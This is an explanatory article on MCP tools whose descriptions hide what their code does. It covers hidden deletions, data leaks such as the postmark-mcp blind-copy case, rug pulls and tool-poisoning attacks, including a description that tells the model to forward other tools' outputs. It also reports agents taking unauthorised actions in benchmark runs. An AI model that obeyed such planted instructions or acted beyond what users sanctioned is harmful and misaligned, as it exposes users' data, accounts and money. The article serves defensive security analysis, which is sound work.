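# Undocumented privileged operations, hidden state changes and unauthorised financial actions behind misleading tool descriptions

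## What an agent and its user can see of a tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by calling software tools. A model on its own can only produce text, but an agent is connected to programs that let it search a mailbox, query a database, edit files or buy a train ticket. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives travel planning as an example. The assistant takes one short prompt and works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary, using separate tools for much of this work.

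The model chooses a tool by reading its name, a list of the inputs it accepts and, usually, a sentence or two of plain English. It does not read the program that runs when it calls the tool. The same developer normally writes both the description and the program, but nothing forces them to agree. If the description leaves something out, a request for a simple lookup can also delete a record, change a setting or charge an account, without the user or the model having chosen to do so.

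### Hosts, servers and the protocol between them

Much of the published work on this problem concerns tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before MCP, developers wrote a custom connector for every pairing of a model provider with a data source. Ten providers and a hundred sources could need a thousand connectors. With MCP, a developer writes a tool once and any application that supports the protocol can use it. When it announced a new version in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits combined. Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure indicates wide use but not the number of users.

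MCP divides the work between a host and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and may ask the user to approve a tool call. It also manages the connections to servers, using a separate component called a client for each one. The server is the program that offers tools and runs their code, either as a process on the user's computer or as a service on the internet.

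Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This protects the user from a server that would collect more than it needs. The host also has limited information about the server. It receives a list of tools and, later, their results, but the protocol does not show it the code that produces those results.

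### One call, step by step

The current specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather lookup as its running example. The sequence is the same for any tool.

1. The host asks the server which tools it offers, and the server replies with a list. The weather entry has a name, `get_weather`, a description, "Get current weather information for a location", and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Here the schema requires one piece of text, the location. An entry can also carry a display title, an icon, a schema for the output and annotations, which are optional machine-readable hints about behaviour (for example, that the tool only reads).
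2. The host passes the names, schemas and descriptions to the model together with the conversation. If the user has connected several servers, the model gets the tools of all of them.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the request to a description and writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "New York". The model executes nothing itself. It produces a structured piece of text for the host to forward.
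4. The host may show the call to the user and wait for approval.
5. The server runs the code behind the name. Whatever that code does, to files or databases or accounts, it does at this point.
6. The server sends back a result, in this case a few words of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host hands the result to the model, and the model writes its answer.

The July 2026 version reworked one variation on this sequence. A server can interrupt a call to ask the user for something, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. An honest developer can therefore warn the user just before a tool acts, but each developer decides whether to include such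 a warning.

Gaire and colleagues report that current research treats human approval, step 4 above, as the primary and often the only defence against harmful agent actions. Yet the specification words this step as a "SHOULD", which in internet standards marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason. The overview page of the previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), is stricter. Under its principles, hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. However, according to the same page, MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The draft overview for the 2026 version keeps both the principles and this caveat.

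Even a host that follows every recommendation has to build its approval prompt from the tool's name, description and arguments, the material from steps 1 and 3. A user who clicks "allow" is therefore approving the developer's account of the tool. That is good enough when the description is accurate. When the description omits an effect, the prompt omits it too, so reading the prompt carefully doesn't reveal it.

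### One description, two programs

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Shandong University study of misleading tool descriptions, gives a constructed example of a server that offers a tool named `query_user_profile`. The tool's description is "Query a user's profile information from the database by user ID", and its one required input is the ID, so anyone would read it as a lookup.

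The example then gives two programs that could have this description. The first fetches the user's name and email address from the database, sets the `last_access` field in the same record to the current time, and returns the profile. The second deletes the user's record without fetching anything and returns a status of "ok".

| | Code that updates the access time | Code that deletes the record |
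|---|---|---|
| Model, before the call | Name, description and the required user ID | Exactly the same |
| User, before the call | Their own request, and perhaps a prompt with the tool's name and the ID | Exactly the same |
| Model, after the call | The name and email it asked for | "ok", and no profile |
| User, after the call | A correct answer | Whatever the model makes of "ok" |
| Server's author | Can see the update in the code, and may think it too minor to mention | Can see that the code deletes and never looks anything up |

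Before the call, therefore, the model has no evidence to distinguish the two programs from each other, or either of them from an honest lookup. A more capable model would be in the same position, because the missing information is not in its input. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "visibility gap" for this situation, in which the model can see a tool's interface but not its implementation.

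After the call, a model that asked for a profile and received only "ok" might tell the user that something looks wrong. But nothing in the result points to a deletion, and a second attempt would return "ok" again, because a database will normally accept an instruction to delete a row that is already gone. If the code had fetched the profile before deleting the record, even this clue would be missing. The model would have received the right name and email, and the user would have received a correct answer about a person whose record no longer existed. The result comes from the same code as the deletion, so it is no more independent as evidence of what the tool did than the description is.

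The milder program is probably the more familiar kind. Many ordinary programs log when someone last opened a record, and a developer could leave this out of a one-line description without meaning to hide it. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case, a weather tool that also saves the queried city to a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They acknowledge that the developer may have a benign reason for all of this, perhaps to support later recommendations. Even so, a user who only asked about the weather ends up with a stored search history.

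If the developer publishes a server's source code, a user with the time and skill can read it before installing the server. This is less reassuring for a remote server, because the user has no ordinary way to confirm that it is running the published code.

### Whose authority the code uses

A program can do only what its permissions allow, so the damage from an undisclosed operation depends heavily on whose permissions the server has. A local server usually has the user's own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that applications warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, which is the application that launched them. On an ordinary desktop computer, even a weather tool can therefore normally access the user's documents and any keys or passwords in readable files, and shut down the user's other programs, although it needs none of these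 abilities.

The guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with minimal default rights. Practice seems to fall short of this. Li and colleagues describe MCP servers as typically running locally with broad system privileges and little isolation.

A remote server works through the accounts the user has connected, rather than through open access to the user's disk. The user signs in to a service or pastes in a key, and the server then holds a token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. The service treats any request with a valid token as the user's own. A token often permits far more than a single tool needs. In the NSA's example, the user grants blanket access to the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the tools may obtain read and write rights across both private and public repositories. A tool that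 only lists open bug reports could be using a token that also permits overwriting the code.

The two arrangements often occur together. A local server that connects to a bank, a broker or a cloud provider can have both the user's rights on the machine and the user's key to the account.

In the `query_user_profile` example, both programs work because the server's database login can write as well as read. If the login could only read, the database would refuse both the update and the deletion, whatever the tool's description said. Neither the model nor the user can tell from the tool's entry in the list that the login can write.

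### No step compares the description with the code

Li and colleagues in February 2026 and Shi and colleagues in June both reported that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no mechanism for verifying a tool's description against its code. The current specification, published on 28 July 2026, does not add one. The next version is planned for 30 March 2027.

The checks in the specification all concern form. The input schema must be valid, servers must validate the inputs they receive, and if a tool declares an output schema, its structured results must conform to it. Clients that connect over the web must also reject tool definitions with certain malformed settings. A call to the deleting version of `query_user_profile` would pass, because the ID is text, as the schema requires, and "ok" is a well-formed reply. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server,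 which leaves open how a host should decide which servers to trust.

A tool's behaviour can also change after the user approves it. A server can notify hosts when its list of tools changes, but rewriting a tool's code without changing its description does not change the list. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh approval, and that users often never learn of the change.

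The protocol in its present form probably could not be used to compare a tool's description with its code, because its messages carry lists, calls and results but not source code. The operator of a remote server may also have good commercial reasons to keep the code private.

Inaccurate documentation misleads human programmers too, but a programmer who builds on a conventional web service chooses the calls in advance and can test them before any customer depends on them. With MCP, the model chooses which tools to call while the user waits, based only on their descriptions. Li and colleagues also contrast MCP with Android, which enforces explicit permission checks on what an app may do, whereas MCP relies on an implicit assumption that tools behave as documented.

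Li and colleagues name three harms that can follow when the assumption fails. An undocumented privileged operation uses authority beyond what the stated task requires. A hidden state mutation is an undisclosed change to stored data, settings or accounts that persists after the call ends. An unauthorised financial action moves money or assets, or commits the user to pay, without the user's request or agreement.

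## How a description can mislead, by mistake or by design

A lookup tool that deletes records clearly contradicts its description. It is harder to say in general when a description and a program disagree, because the description may be one sentence of English and the program several hundred lines of code. Shi and colleagues propose a formal definition that works well for clear cases but needs some supplementing for minor ones.

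### The definition, in symbols and in words

They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is what the model can see, which means the name, the input schema and the text. C is the code. They then separate a tool's functionality, written Φ (phi), from its effects, written Ψ (psi). Functionality is the job the tool does for whoever calls it. Effects are what a call does to the surroundings, such as files, settings, network traffic and processor load. The label "claim" marks what the description states or implies, and "act" marks what the code does. A mismatch exists when

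`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

There is a mismatch if a tool's claimed functionality differs from its actual functionality, or if the description omits any of the tool's actual effects. The condition on functionality is stricter, because overstating what the tool does and leaving part of it out both create a mismatch. Disclosing an effect that the tool doesn't have is allowed, so a developer can warn that a tool may write to the disk even if it never does.

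Neither version of `query_user_profile` matches its description. One fetches the profile as described but also updates the access time, which the description doesn't disclose. The other deletes the record instead of fetching the profile.

The one-way rule for effects leaves a loophole. A developer could write "may modify any data" on every tool and always satisfy that half of the definition, while telling the model nothing useful. Shi and colleagues would probably still classify such a description as a mismatch, because they count vagueness as one kind.

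### Seven subtypes and three harms

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrate all of them with variations on a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and the user's cloud storage, and merges the results |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
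| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the search folder to every account on the machine, then searches |
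| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the search terms to a remote server |

The subtypes don't cover every mismatch. Suppose a developer describes a tool as searching local and cloud files, but the code searches local files and email. The general definition includes this case, but no single subtype fits, since "undeclared" formally requires the code to do everything claimed and more, and "overclaimed" requires it to do strictly less. Shi and colleagues handle cases that don't fit neatly into one subtype by giving a tool more than one label. They found a real tool that saves generated code to a file and changes the file's permissions, and they labelled it both undeclared functionality and state mutation.

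Only one of the three harms, the hidden state mutation, has a subtype of its own. The others can arise in several ways.

Undeclared functionality is the most direct source of undocumented privileged operations. For example, searching cloud storage requires the user's cloud login, while searching local files does not. A misclaimed tool can also use excess authority, as the deleting version does, and so can a state mutation that changes permissions. Data leakage also involves an undocumented privileged operation when the code reads a secret in order to leak it. One real tool, described as "Echo a message as a tool", returned the message with the server's secret key attached.

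Hidden state mutations can also appear under other labels. The misclaimed search tool leaves the user with one fewer file, and the full-disk index remains after the search ends. Shi and colleagues found a document-reading tool that returns text as described but saves an intermediate file on each call. They classified it as resource overconsumption because the files pile up, but each file is also a lasting state change.

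Unauthorised financial actions have no subtype of their own. A hidden purchase would count as undeclared functionality, or as a state mutation, since it changes an account. A metered charge comes closest to resource overconsumption if money counts as a resource, though Shi and colleagues' examples are processor time, bandwidth and disk space. Ambiguity can lead to any of the three harms. For example, a tool described as "Manage the user's portfolio" might report a balance or sell the shares.

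### When the missing feature is a safeguard

Overclaiming is usually the least dangerous subtype. If the user wants a file from cloud storage and the tool searches only the local disk, the task fails and somebody notices. Shi and colleagues found overclaiming more often than any other subtype and suggest that many developers describe features they intend to build.

Two real tools were described as having safeguards that their code lacked. One, which submits orders to the MAX exchange, had a description stating that a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submitted the order directly. The other offered to "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database". SQL, the standard language for database commands, can alter or delete records as well as read them. The code ran any SQL it received without validation and made any changes permanent.

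In both cases the code does less than the developer claimed, which leaves the user more exposed. The task still succeeds, so no failure draws attention to the problem. The false promise can also lead an agent to skip asking the user "shall I place this order?" because it expects the tool to ask. A description that didn't mention confirmation would have been safer. The developer of the order tool may have been thinking of the host's own approval prompt, but the protocol only recommends that hosts show one.

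### Which omissions matter?

Taken literally, the condition on effects would make every tool's description misleading. Every call uses some processor time, and most servers probably write to a log. No developer lists all these effects, and users wouldn't want to read such a list.

Under the formal subtypes, resource use counts as a mismatch only above a set threshold, and data leakage counts only when sensitive data goes to an outside destination. State mutation has no such limit, so formally an undisclosed change of a single byte is a mismatch. In practice, Shi and colleagues are less strict. They use a language model to compare descriptions with code, and in disputed cases they instruct it to decide whether an alleged mismatch is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick". This is sensible, but it leaves the meaning of "significant" to the model.

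A clearer test is whether knowing about the effect would change which tool the agent chooses or whether the user consents to the call. If it would change neither, the developer can leave the effect out of the description. This may even help, because the model reads the descriptions of every connected tool and is more likely to overlook an important effect in a long list of trivial ones.

A weather tool might save each forecast for ten minutes to answer repeated questions faster, without this being mentioned in its description. That omission is acceptable because an agent would pick the tool anyway and a user is unlikely to object. But a user might well object if a document tool used the same caching code to keep readable copies of medical letters on a shared computer. Judging an omission therefore requires knowing what the tool stores and where, not just that it caches data.

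Usage logs are less clear-cut. If a server only counts calls to each tool, nobody's decision depends on knowing that. If it records what each user asked about and sends this to an analytics service, some users would refuse and many wouldn't care. An agent choosing between two equally good weather tools for a user who has asked for privacy would pick the one that doesn't send this data. The developer doesn't know in advance which kind of user will install the tool, and disclosure takes one short sentence, so it seems right to disclose whenever a reasonable minority of users would object.

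Deletion nearly always fails the test. An agent looking up a profile would never choose a tool it knew would delete that profile, and the user would not agree to the deletion. The exception is code that deletes its own temporary files, which changes nothing that the user had before the call.

The access-time update in `query_user_profile` wouldn't matter in most databases, but it could if the company deletes accounts that nobody has opened for two years. An agent that looked through old accounts to decide which to close would then restart the two-year period for every account it checked. The tool's developer might not know about this policy.

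Repetition also complicates the test. One intermediate file is trivial, but an agent may call a tool hundreds of times a day. The test therefore has to account for how heavily agents will use the tool, which may be much more than a developer sees when trying it by hand.

The risk from undisclosed code also depends on whether it ever runs. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. It argues that inspecting the files can show that two claims conflict, but not whether the agent will encounter the conflict during execution or what effect it will have. The same reasoning applies to tools. A hidden deletion that runs only when the caller sets an obscure option may never harm anyone, so it should rank below a deletion that happens on every call. The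 description should still mention it, because a user deciding whether to install the tool would want to know.

### Four problems that resemble a mismatch

Security researchers have catalogued many ways a tool can go wrong, several of which are easy to confuse with a mismatch. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, with separate entries for threats that work by different mechanisms or need different countermeasures. None of the 38 titles refers to a description that is simply wrong, perhaps because the list covers threats, and a description can be wrong through carelessness, without an attacker.

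Tool poisoning means putting instructions to the model inside a tool description. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool whose description tells the model to call it after every other tool and pass along their outputs for a "security check". The harm begins when the model reads the text and obeys it. When a description doesn't match its code, the text can be short, bland and free of instructions, and the harm comes from the code. Shi and colleagues add that a poisoned description need not be inconsistent with its code. The "security check" tool does receive the outputs of other tools, as its description demands. An attacker can combine the two methods.

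In prompt injection through outside data, hostile instructions are contained in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a file. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read such a file, the text led it to use another tool to take data out of private repositories. The tool that read the file did its stated job, so a more accurate description of it would not have helped.

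An ordinary vulnerability is a programming error that lets an outsider misuse a program. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that a server is ordinary code with ordinary flaws, whatever its description. In 2025 researchers disclosed such a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects applications to remote servers. According to Shen and colleagues, a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine by sending a specially made web address during sign-in. A vulnerability does harm only when somebody supplies hostile input, whereas a mismatch between description and behaviour can do harm on every normal call. The distinction is less clear when the description mentions safety. The "safe" SQL tool, for example, has both an exploitable flaw and a false description.

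A tool has excessive permissions if it can do more than its task requires, whether or not it ever does. Shen and colleagues mention an email summariser that can also delete and send messages. Its description may be accurate, and its code may only summarise. The extra permissions do harm only when something else goes wrong, such as a mismatch, a vulnerability or an injected instruction.

### How honest developers end up with false descriptions

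*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that developers can write the descriptions of MCP tools however they like, and that gaps between what users expect and what a server supports have become common. Most of these gaps probably arise without malicious intent.

Stale documentation is the simplest cause of misleading descriptions. A developer writes an accurate description, later changes the code and forgets to update the text. The program still runs, and its tests still pass unless one of them compares the description with the behaviour. Such a test is awkward to write.

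Feature drift makes a description misleading more gradually. Developers might add an access-time update to a profile-fetching tool for the support team, then an analytics call for the product team. Each addition seems too small to mention in the description, and nobody decides to conceal anything. Permissions can drift too. Shen and colleagues describe a GitHub server that starts with read-only access, gains write access for a new feature, and keeps it after the developers drop the feature.

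Copied templates can spread an error across many tools. Shi and colleagues found a tool whose description offered local weather forecasts but whose code looked up exchange rates. They don't explain how this happened, but a developer who copied a weather tool and never changed the text would produce this result. Their broader data fit the idea. On servers with several mismatched tools, about two thirds of those tools shared their server's most common subtype. They suggest shared habits, documentation styles and templates as a plausible explanation, but a single dishonest developer could also repeat the same trick.

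The standard MCP software for Python can also contribute to misleading descriptions. Python programmers often begin a function with a docstring, a short note explaining it to other programmers. Unless the developer supplies a separate description, the software uses the docstring as the tool's description. A note meant to remind a colleague what a function is for can then become the only information a model has about it. If there is no docstring either, the tool appears with no description, and Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers don't realise this.

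### Concealment in the code

An attacker can produce the same gap on purpose. Zhao and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, studied what a malicious server could do if its author follows the protocol correctly and everyone else is honest. They sorted the attacks into twelve categories by the part of the server that carries them. In a "tool logic attack", the harmful behaviour is in the code that runs when the model calls the tool. The attacker can offer several useful, harmless tools alongside the malicious one so that the server seems trustworthy.

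A misleading description can cause harm even if no data is stolen. Under the protocol as it stood in 2025, a server could ask the user's model to generate text. Zhao and colleagues imagine a poem generator that secretly uses this feature to have the model write advertising copy at the user's expense.

To test the attacks, the researchers built one demonstration server for each category and tried most of them in three host applications (Claude Desktop, Cursor and the open-source framework fast-agent) with five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. This gave ten combinations of host and model. They ran each attack 15 times per combination, always in a new conversation, and counted a success when the server achieved its intended effect without the host or model stopping it. The tool logic attack succeeded every time in all ten combinations.

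That result is less impressive than it sounds. No host compared the tool's behaviour with its declared function, so nothing could stop the attack once the model had called the tool. The models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, but that matters little here, because an ordinary description gives even a strong model no reason to refuse. The researchers also used only one server for this category and installed it locally themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would install such a server or how well the attack would work in a well-isolated environment.

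Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, but they never succeeded against GPT-4o in Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues gave fast-agent Cursor's standing instructions, the success rate in fast-agent fell from 100% to 6.7%. Careful instructions can therefore make a model suspicious of a strange description, but they can't make it suspicious of code it never sees.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalTool* that earlier work concentrated on tool names and descriptions that would attract users and models, and left the malicious code largely unexplored. They used a coding model to generate 1,300 malicious tools from scratch and to hide malicious behaviour in copies of 5,727 real ones. Because these tools were made for research, their number doesn't indicate how many such tools are in circulation, but they do show that an otherwise useful tool can contain malicious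 code.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented real case dates from September 2025. Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' applications, had published the code of an official MCP server on GitHub, but not on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. Someone else published the code on npm as postmark-mcp.

Koi, the security firm that reported the case, found that the first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address Koi linked to the developer. Koi reports that nothing else changed. When the model called the tool to send an email, the email arrived and the tool reported success.

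Under Shi and colleagues' scheme, this is data leakage. It is also an undocumented privileged operation, because the server had authority to send mail in the user's name and used it to write to someone the user had never heard of.

The scale is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against this kind of attack, estimated that around 300 organisations were using the package and that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. The firm admits that this is guesswork, based on about 1,500 downloads a week and the assumptions that a fifth were in active use and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and automated builds may inflate even that figure.

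The reported dates also fit poorly with the usual account of the case. Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious, and Postmark wrote that the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". But according to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer spent only two days building trust, and the case is better evidence that a familiar name can mislead users than that a developer can win their trust slowly and then exploit it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

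Koi asked the developer for an explanation and received none. The developer deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations but left existing copies running.

A malicious server can do harm without a misleading tool description. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) concerns a package that used the name of an official database server and sent details of the user's machine to an outside address during installation. This happened before the model had read any tool descriptions, so even a perfect check of descriptions against tool code would have come too late.

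### Changes after approval

A developer who read all of postmark-mcp's code on 16 September would have found nothing wrong with it, but a change the next day made the tool harmful. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a tool turns harmful after users have accepted it.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the danger for local servers to two convenience features. Most hosts start every registered server automatically, without asking the user again. The settings that a developer gives users to copy may also make the host fetch the latest version of the package at each start. With both in place, a user can approve one program and later run a different one without doing anything in between. The operator of a remote server can replace its code without the user's machine downloading anything.

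The description can change too, but a host is more likely to notice that than a change to the code, because it receives the text and could compare it with a saved copy. Shen and colleagues warn that a server can silently replace its descriptions, and that a client has no way to verify that a tool's code is unchanged since the user authorised it. Integrity checks, such as fixing a package to one exact version, can partly close this gap for local servers.

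Refusing all changes would block security fixes, and most updates are innocent. A developer who adds an analytics call in a routine release changes what the tool does after the user approved it, without intending to deceive anyone.

### Does it matter whether the developer meant it?

The harm done by a single call does not depend on intent. A record deleted because of a stale description is lost just as it would be if the description were malicious. Shi and colleagues therefore define a mismatch without reference to the developer's purpose, and they decline to attribute malicious intent to individual developers.

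Over many calls, it matters whether a misleading description is deliberate. Honest errors are more or less random, and the developer has good reason to fix them once someone complains. An attacker chooses what to take and when, and keeps the tool working so that nobody complains. The malicious line in postmark-mcp is so damaging partly because it doesn't disrupt the tool's normal operation. An honest mistake in the same place would more likely have sent mail to the wrong person and drawn complaints immediately. Attackers can also find and exploit honest mismatches.

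Intent also changes the remedy. If a description is out of date, the user can report the problem, wait for a correction and carry on. For postmark-mcp, Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) instead advises users to assume exposure, uninstall the package, replace any credentials sent through it and search their email logs. Better templates and reminders to update the text will help careless developers but won't stop dishonest ones, who will write whatever description passes the check. Limiting what the code can do works against both.

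Users often can't tell whether a developer wrote a misleading description by mistake or by design. The echo tool that returned a secret key might be theft, a forgotten debugging line or an exercise for students, and the code looks the same in each case. With postmark-mcp, the private address, the silence and the hasty deletion make an innocent explanation very hard to believe, though Koi could only speculate about the motive. A user who has just discovered an undisclosed transfer of data usually has less evidence than that, and would be wise to replace the credentials before asking about motives. Even an honest omission becomes deliberate if the developer leaves the description unchanged after being told that the tool deletes records.

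## How an omission becomes an action the user never sanctioned

The user's complaint is that the tool did something they never agreed to, whether the developer was careless or dishonest. To judge that complaint, we need to know what the user did agree to.

### What the user has agreed to

Users can sanction an action by asking for it, by making a request that reasonably implies it, or by approving it when the host prompts them. Someone who writes "book me the 9.40 to Leeds" has asked for a train ticket. The request also implies paying the fare and probably a confirmation email, but not travel insurance. If the agent suggests insurance and the user clicks "allow", they have sanctioned that too.

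Most of the difficulty is in working out what a request implies, because "clean up my inbox" may or may not cover deleting anything. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that checks whether an agent finished the job and stayed within its authority. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% on the others. Asking the user would often resolve the ambiguity, but agents don't always learn to ask. In the training experiments of *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no version of the agent learned to ask on unfamiliar tasks with an ambiguous contact.

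In those cases the agent misjudged the request. When a tool's description is misleading, the agent may understand the request perfectly and choose the tool that appears to fit it best, but the code then does something else. Better judgement about what users want would not prevent this.

*AgentTriage* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing security failures in agents, points out that writing an authorised report and overwriting a protected file are effects of the same type. So neither the type of effect nor the tool's name can show whether the user authorised a particular call.

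### Why clicking "allow" doesn't cover a hidden effect

Shi and colleagues found a real tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR turns scanned pages into text). Its code uploads the file to an outside service, although "local" suggests that the file stays on the user's computer.

An approval covers the action as the prompt described it, plus whatever that action obviously involves. Suppose a user approves a call to convert a scanned employment contract to text. They have agreed to let a program read the contract and produce text from it, but not to send the contract to another company, because nobody asked them about that.

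A user's approval still stands if the omission would have changed hardly anyone's answer. Some users would have accepted the upload if they had known about it, perhaps because they use online converters every day, but the developer can't treat their likely answer as consent from everyone.

### Does installing a server mean accepting what it does?

One could object that the user already consented by installing the server. People accept most software this way. Nobody approves each file that a word processor writes, and if a program asked about every effect, its users would soon click through without reading. If the source code is public, the user could also have inspected it. The objection seems about right for a programmer who read the code and pinned the server to that version.

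The idea that installing a server means knowingly accepting what it does fits most users badly. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, observe that connecting two systems used to require an engineer who read the specifications and reviewed the security, whereas MCP lets end users do it themselves. Someone who installs a server to help with customer support may not realise that the agent can now read every ticket. When they wrote, a developer had to prove control of a GitHub repository or a web domain to list a server in the official MCP registry, but nobody reviewed the code or scanned it for malware. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) concludes from its own tests that users are likely to install malicious servers.

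The installed server may also change later, as postmark-mcp did. In a company, the person who installed the server is often not the person whose data it handles.

A user who installs a server therefore accepts, at most, that it has a range of abilities. Someone who installs a broker's server, for example, accepts that it can place orders on request, but not that it will place one when they check a price. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) sets a stricter standard called tool integrity. The system running a component must prevent it from producing undeclared effects, such as reading unrelated files or contacting unadvertised addresses, even after the user has installed it. This seems the better default, because disclosing a component's effects takes the developer far less work than reading the whole program would take the user.

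### The argument in four premises

If installation doesn't amount to consent, an omission can lead to an unsanctioned action as follows:

1. The agent chooses the tool by its description.
2. The user's approval, if the host asks for it, rests on the same text.
3. The code acts with the user's authority.
4. The result does not reveal the effect.

The first three premises explain how the action happens. The fourth explains why the agent may repeat the call a hundred times, but it can't cause the first call, which is over by the time the result arrives. Each premise is broadly right and has a reasonable objection.

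### The agent chooses by the description

*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested how strongly descriptions influence agents by placing tools with manipulative descriptions alongside ordinary ones. In one test, the added description presented its tool as the best option. In another, it changed how the agent used a different, harmless tool. Both manipulations succeeded in more than 70% of attempts, though this figure is rough because each test had only ten attempts. The input schema rarely adds much information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a `send_message` function whose schema does not specify permitted recipients, side effects or how long the service keeps the data.

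An agent also has information beyond the description, such as the server's name. But the developer chooses both, so the name is no more reliable. Zhao and colleagues show how a model could mistake a server called "official-paypal-server" for PayPal's real server when the real one has a plainer name.

Sometimes the parts of a tool that a model can see contradict each other. The tool that claimed to offer weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates had a function named `query_exchange_rates`. If the developer registered the tool under that name, a careful model could have noticed the mismatch. An undisclosed side effect creates no such contradiction, because every visible part describes the same harmless task.

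Source code would be much better evidence. A coding agent with access to the user's files could read a local server's code before calling it, though probably few agents do so unprompted. The agent usually can't read a remote server's code.

An agent's past experience with a tool can also mislead it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) found that agents often repeat a call that worked before, even when the tool's current definition shows that it has changed. Correcting a misleading description may therefore not change how agents with experience of the tool use it.

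### The user approves the same text

Many hosts can show the arguments of a call as well as the tool's description. This helps when the danger is in the arguments the model has written. If a tool runs database commands, the command is an argument, and a user who knows SQL can see that it deletes a table. Seeing the arguments doesn't help with `query_user_profile`, whose only argument is a user ID.

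A server can also ask the user for confirmation during a call, but the developer writes that message too. Zhao and colleagues imagine a restaurant-booking tool that announces a "free meal" lottery and asks users for a government ID number to claim the prize. An accurate message would solve the problem, but the developer could also solve it by writing an accurate tool description.

Approval is even weaker when users don't read prompts or tell the host to stop showing them, as many do. The other objection is that such approval doesn't rest on any text, but a user who permits all future calls to a tool does so because of what it appeared to do or because an annotation marked it as read-only. They have accepted the risk that the agent will search their files at an inconvenient moment, but it is hard to see how they have accepted that the search will delete something.

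### The code acts with the user's authority

The code often has more authority than its task needs, and the developer can expand that authority through the launch settings that users copy into their host. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the settings start the server inside a container, which normally isolates a program, but give the server access to the computer's whole disk. A user could easily take the word "container" as a sign of safety.

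But users and companies can issue tokens with narrow permissions. A token that can't place orders stops an order hidden in a price-lookup tool, just as a read-only login would stop the deletion in `query_user_profile`. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because such tokens prevent the harm even if nobody notices the deception.

Limiting a tool's permissions prevents a hidden effect only when that effect needs a permission that the stated task doesn't. An email tool must be able to send email, and the same permission lets it send a blind copy to a stranger, as postmark-mcp did. Preventing that would require a permission limited to the recipients the user had named, which few services offer. A PDF converter that secretly uploads a contract must be able to read it, so file permissions can't protect the contract, but a sandbox without internet access would block the upload.

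### The result does not reveal the effect

The developer's code writes the tool's result, so the result contains only what the developer chose to report. Results are sometimes wrong even in tools that researchers build to test agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared such tools with their documentation. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment, a banking tool ignores an instruction to stop a scheduled payment from recurring and still reports that it has updated the payment. A tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical tasks, reports success without writing anything.

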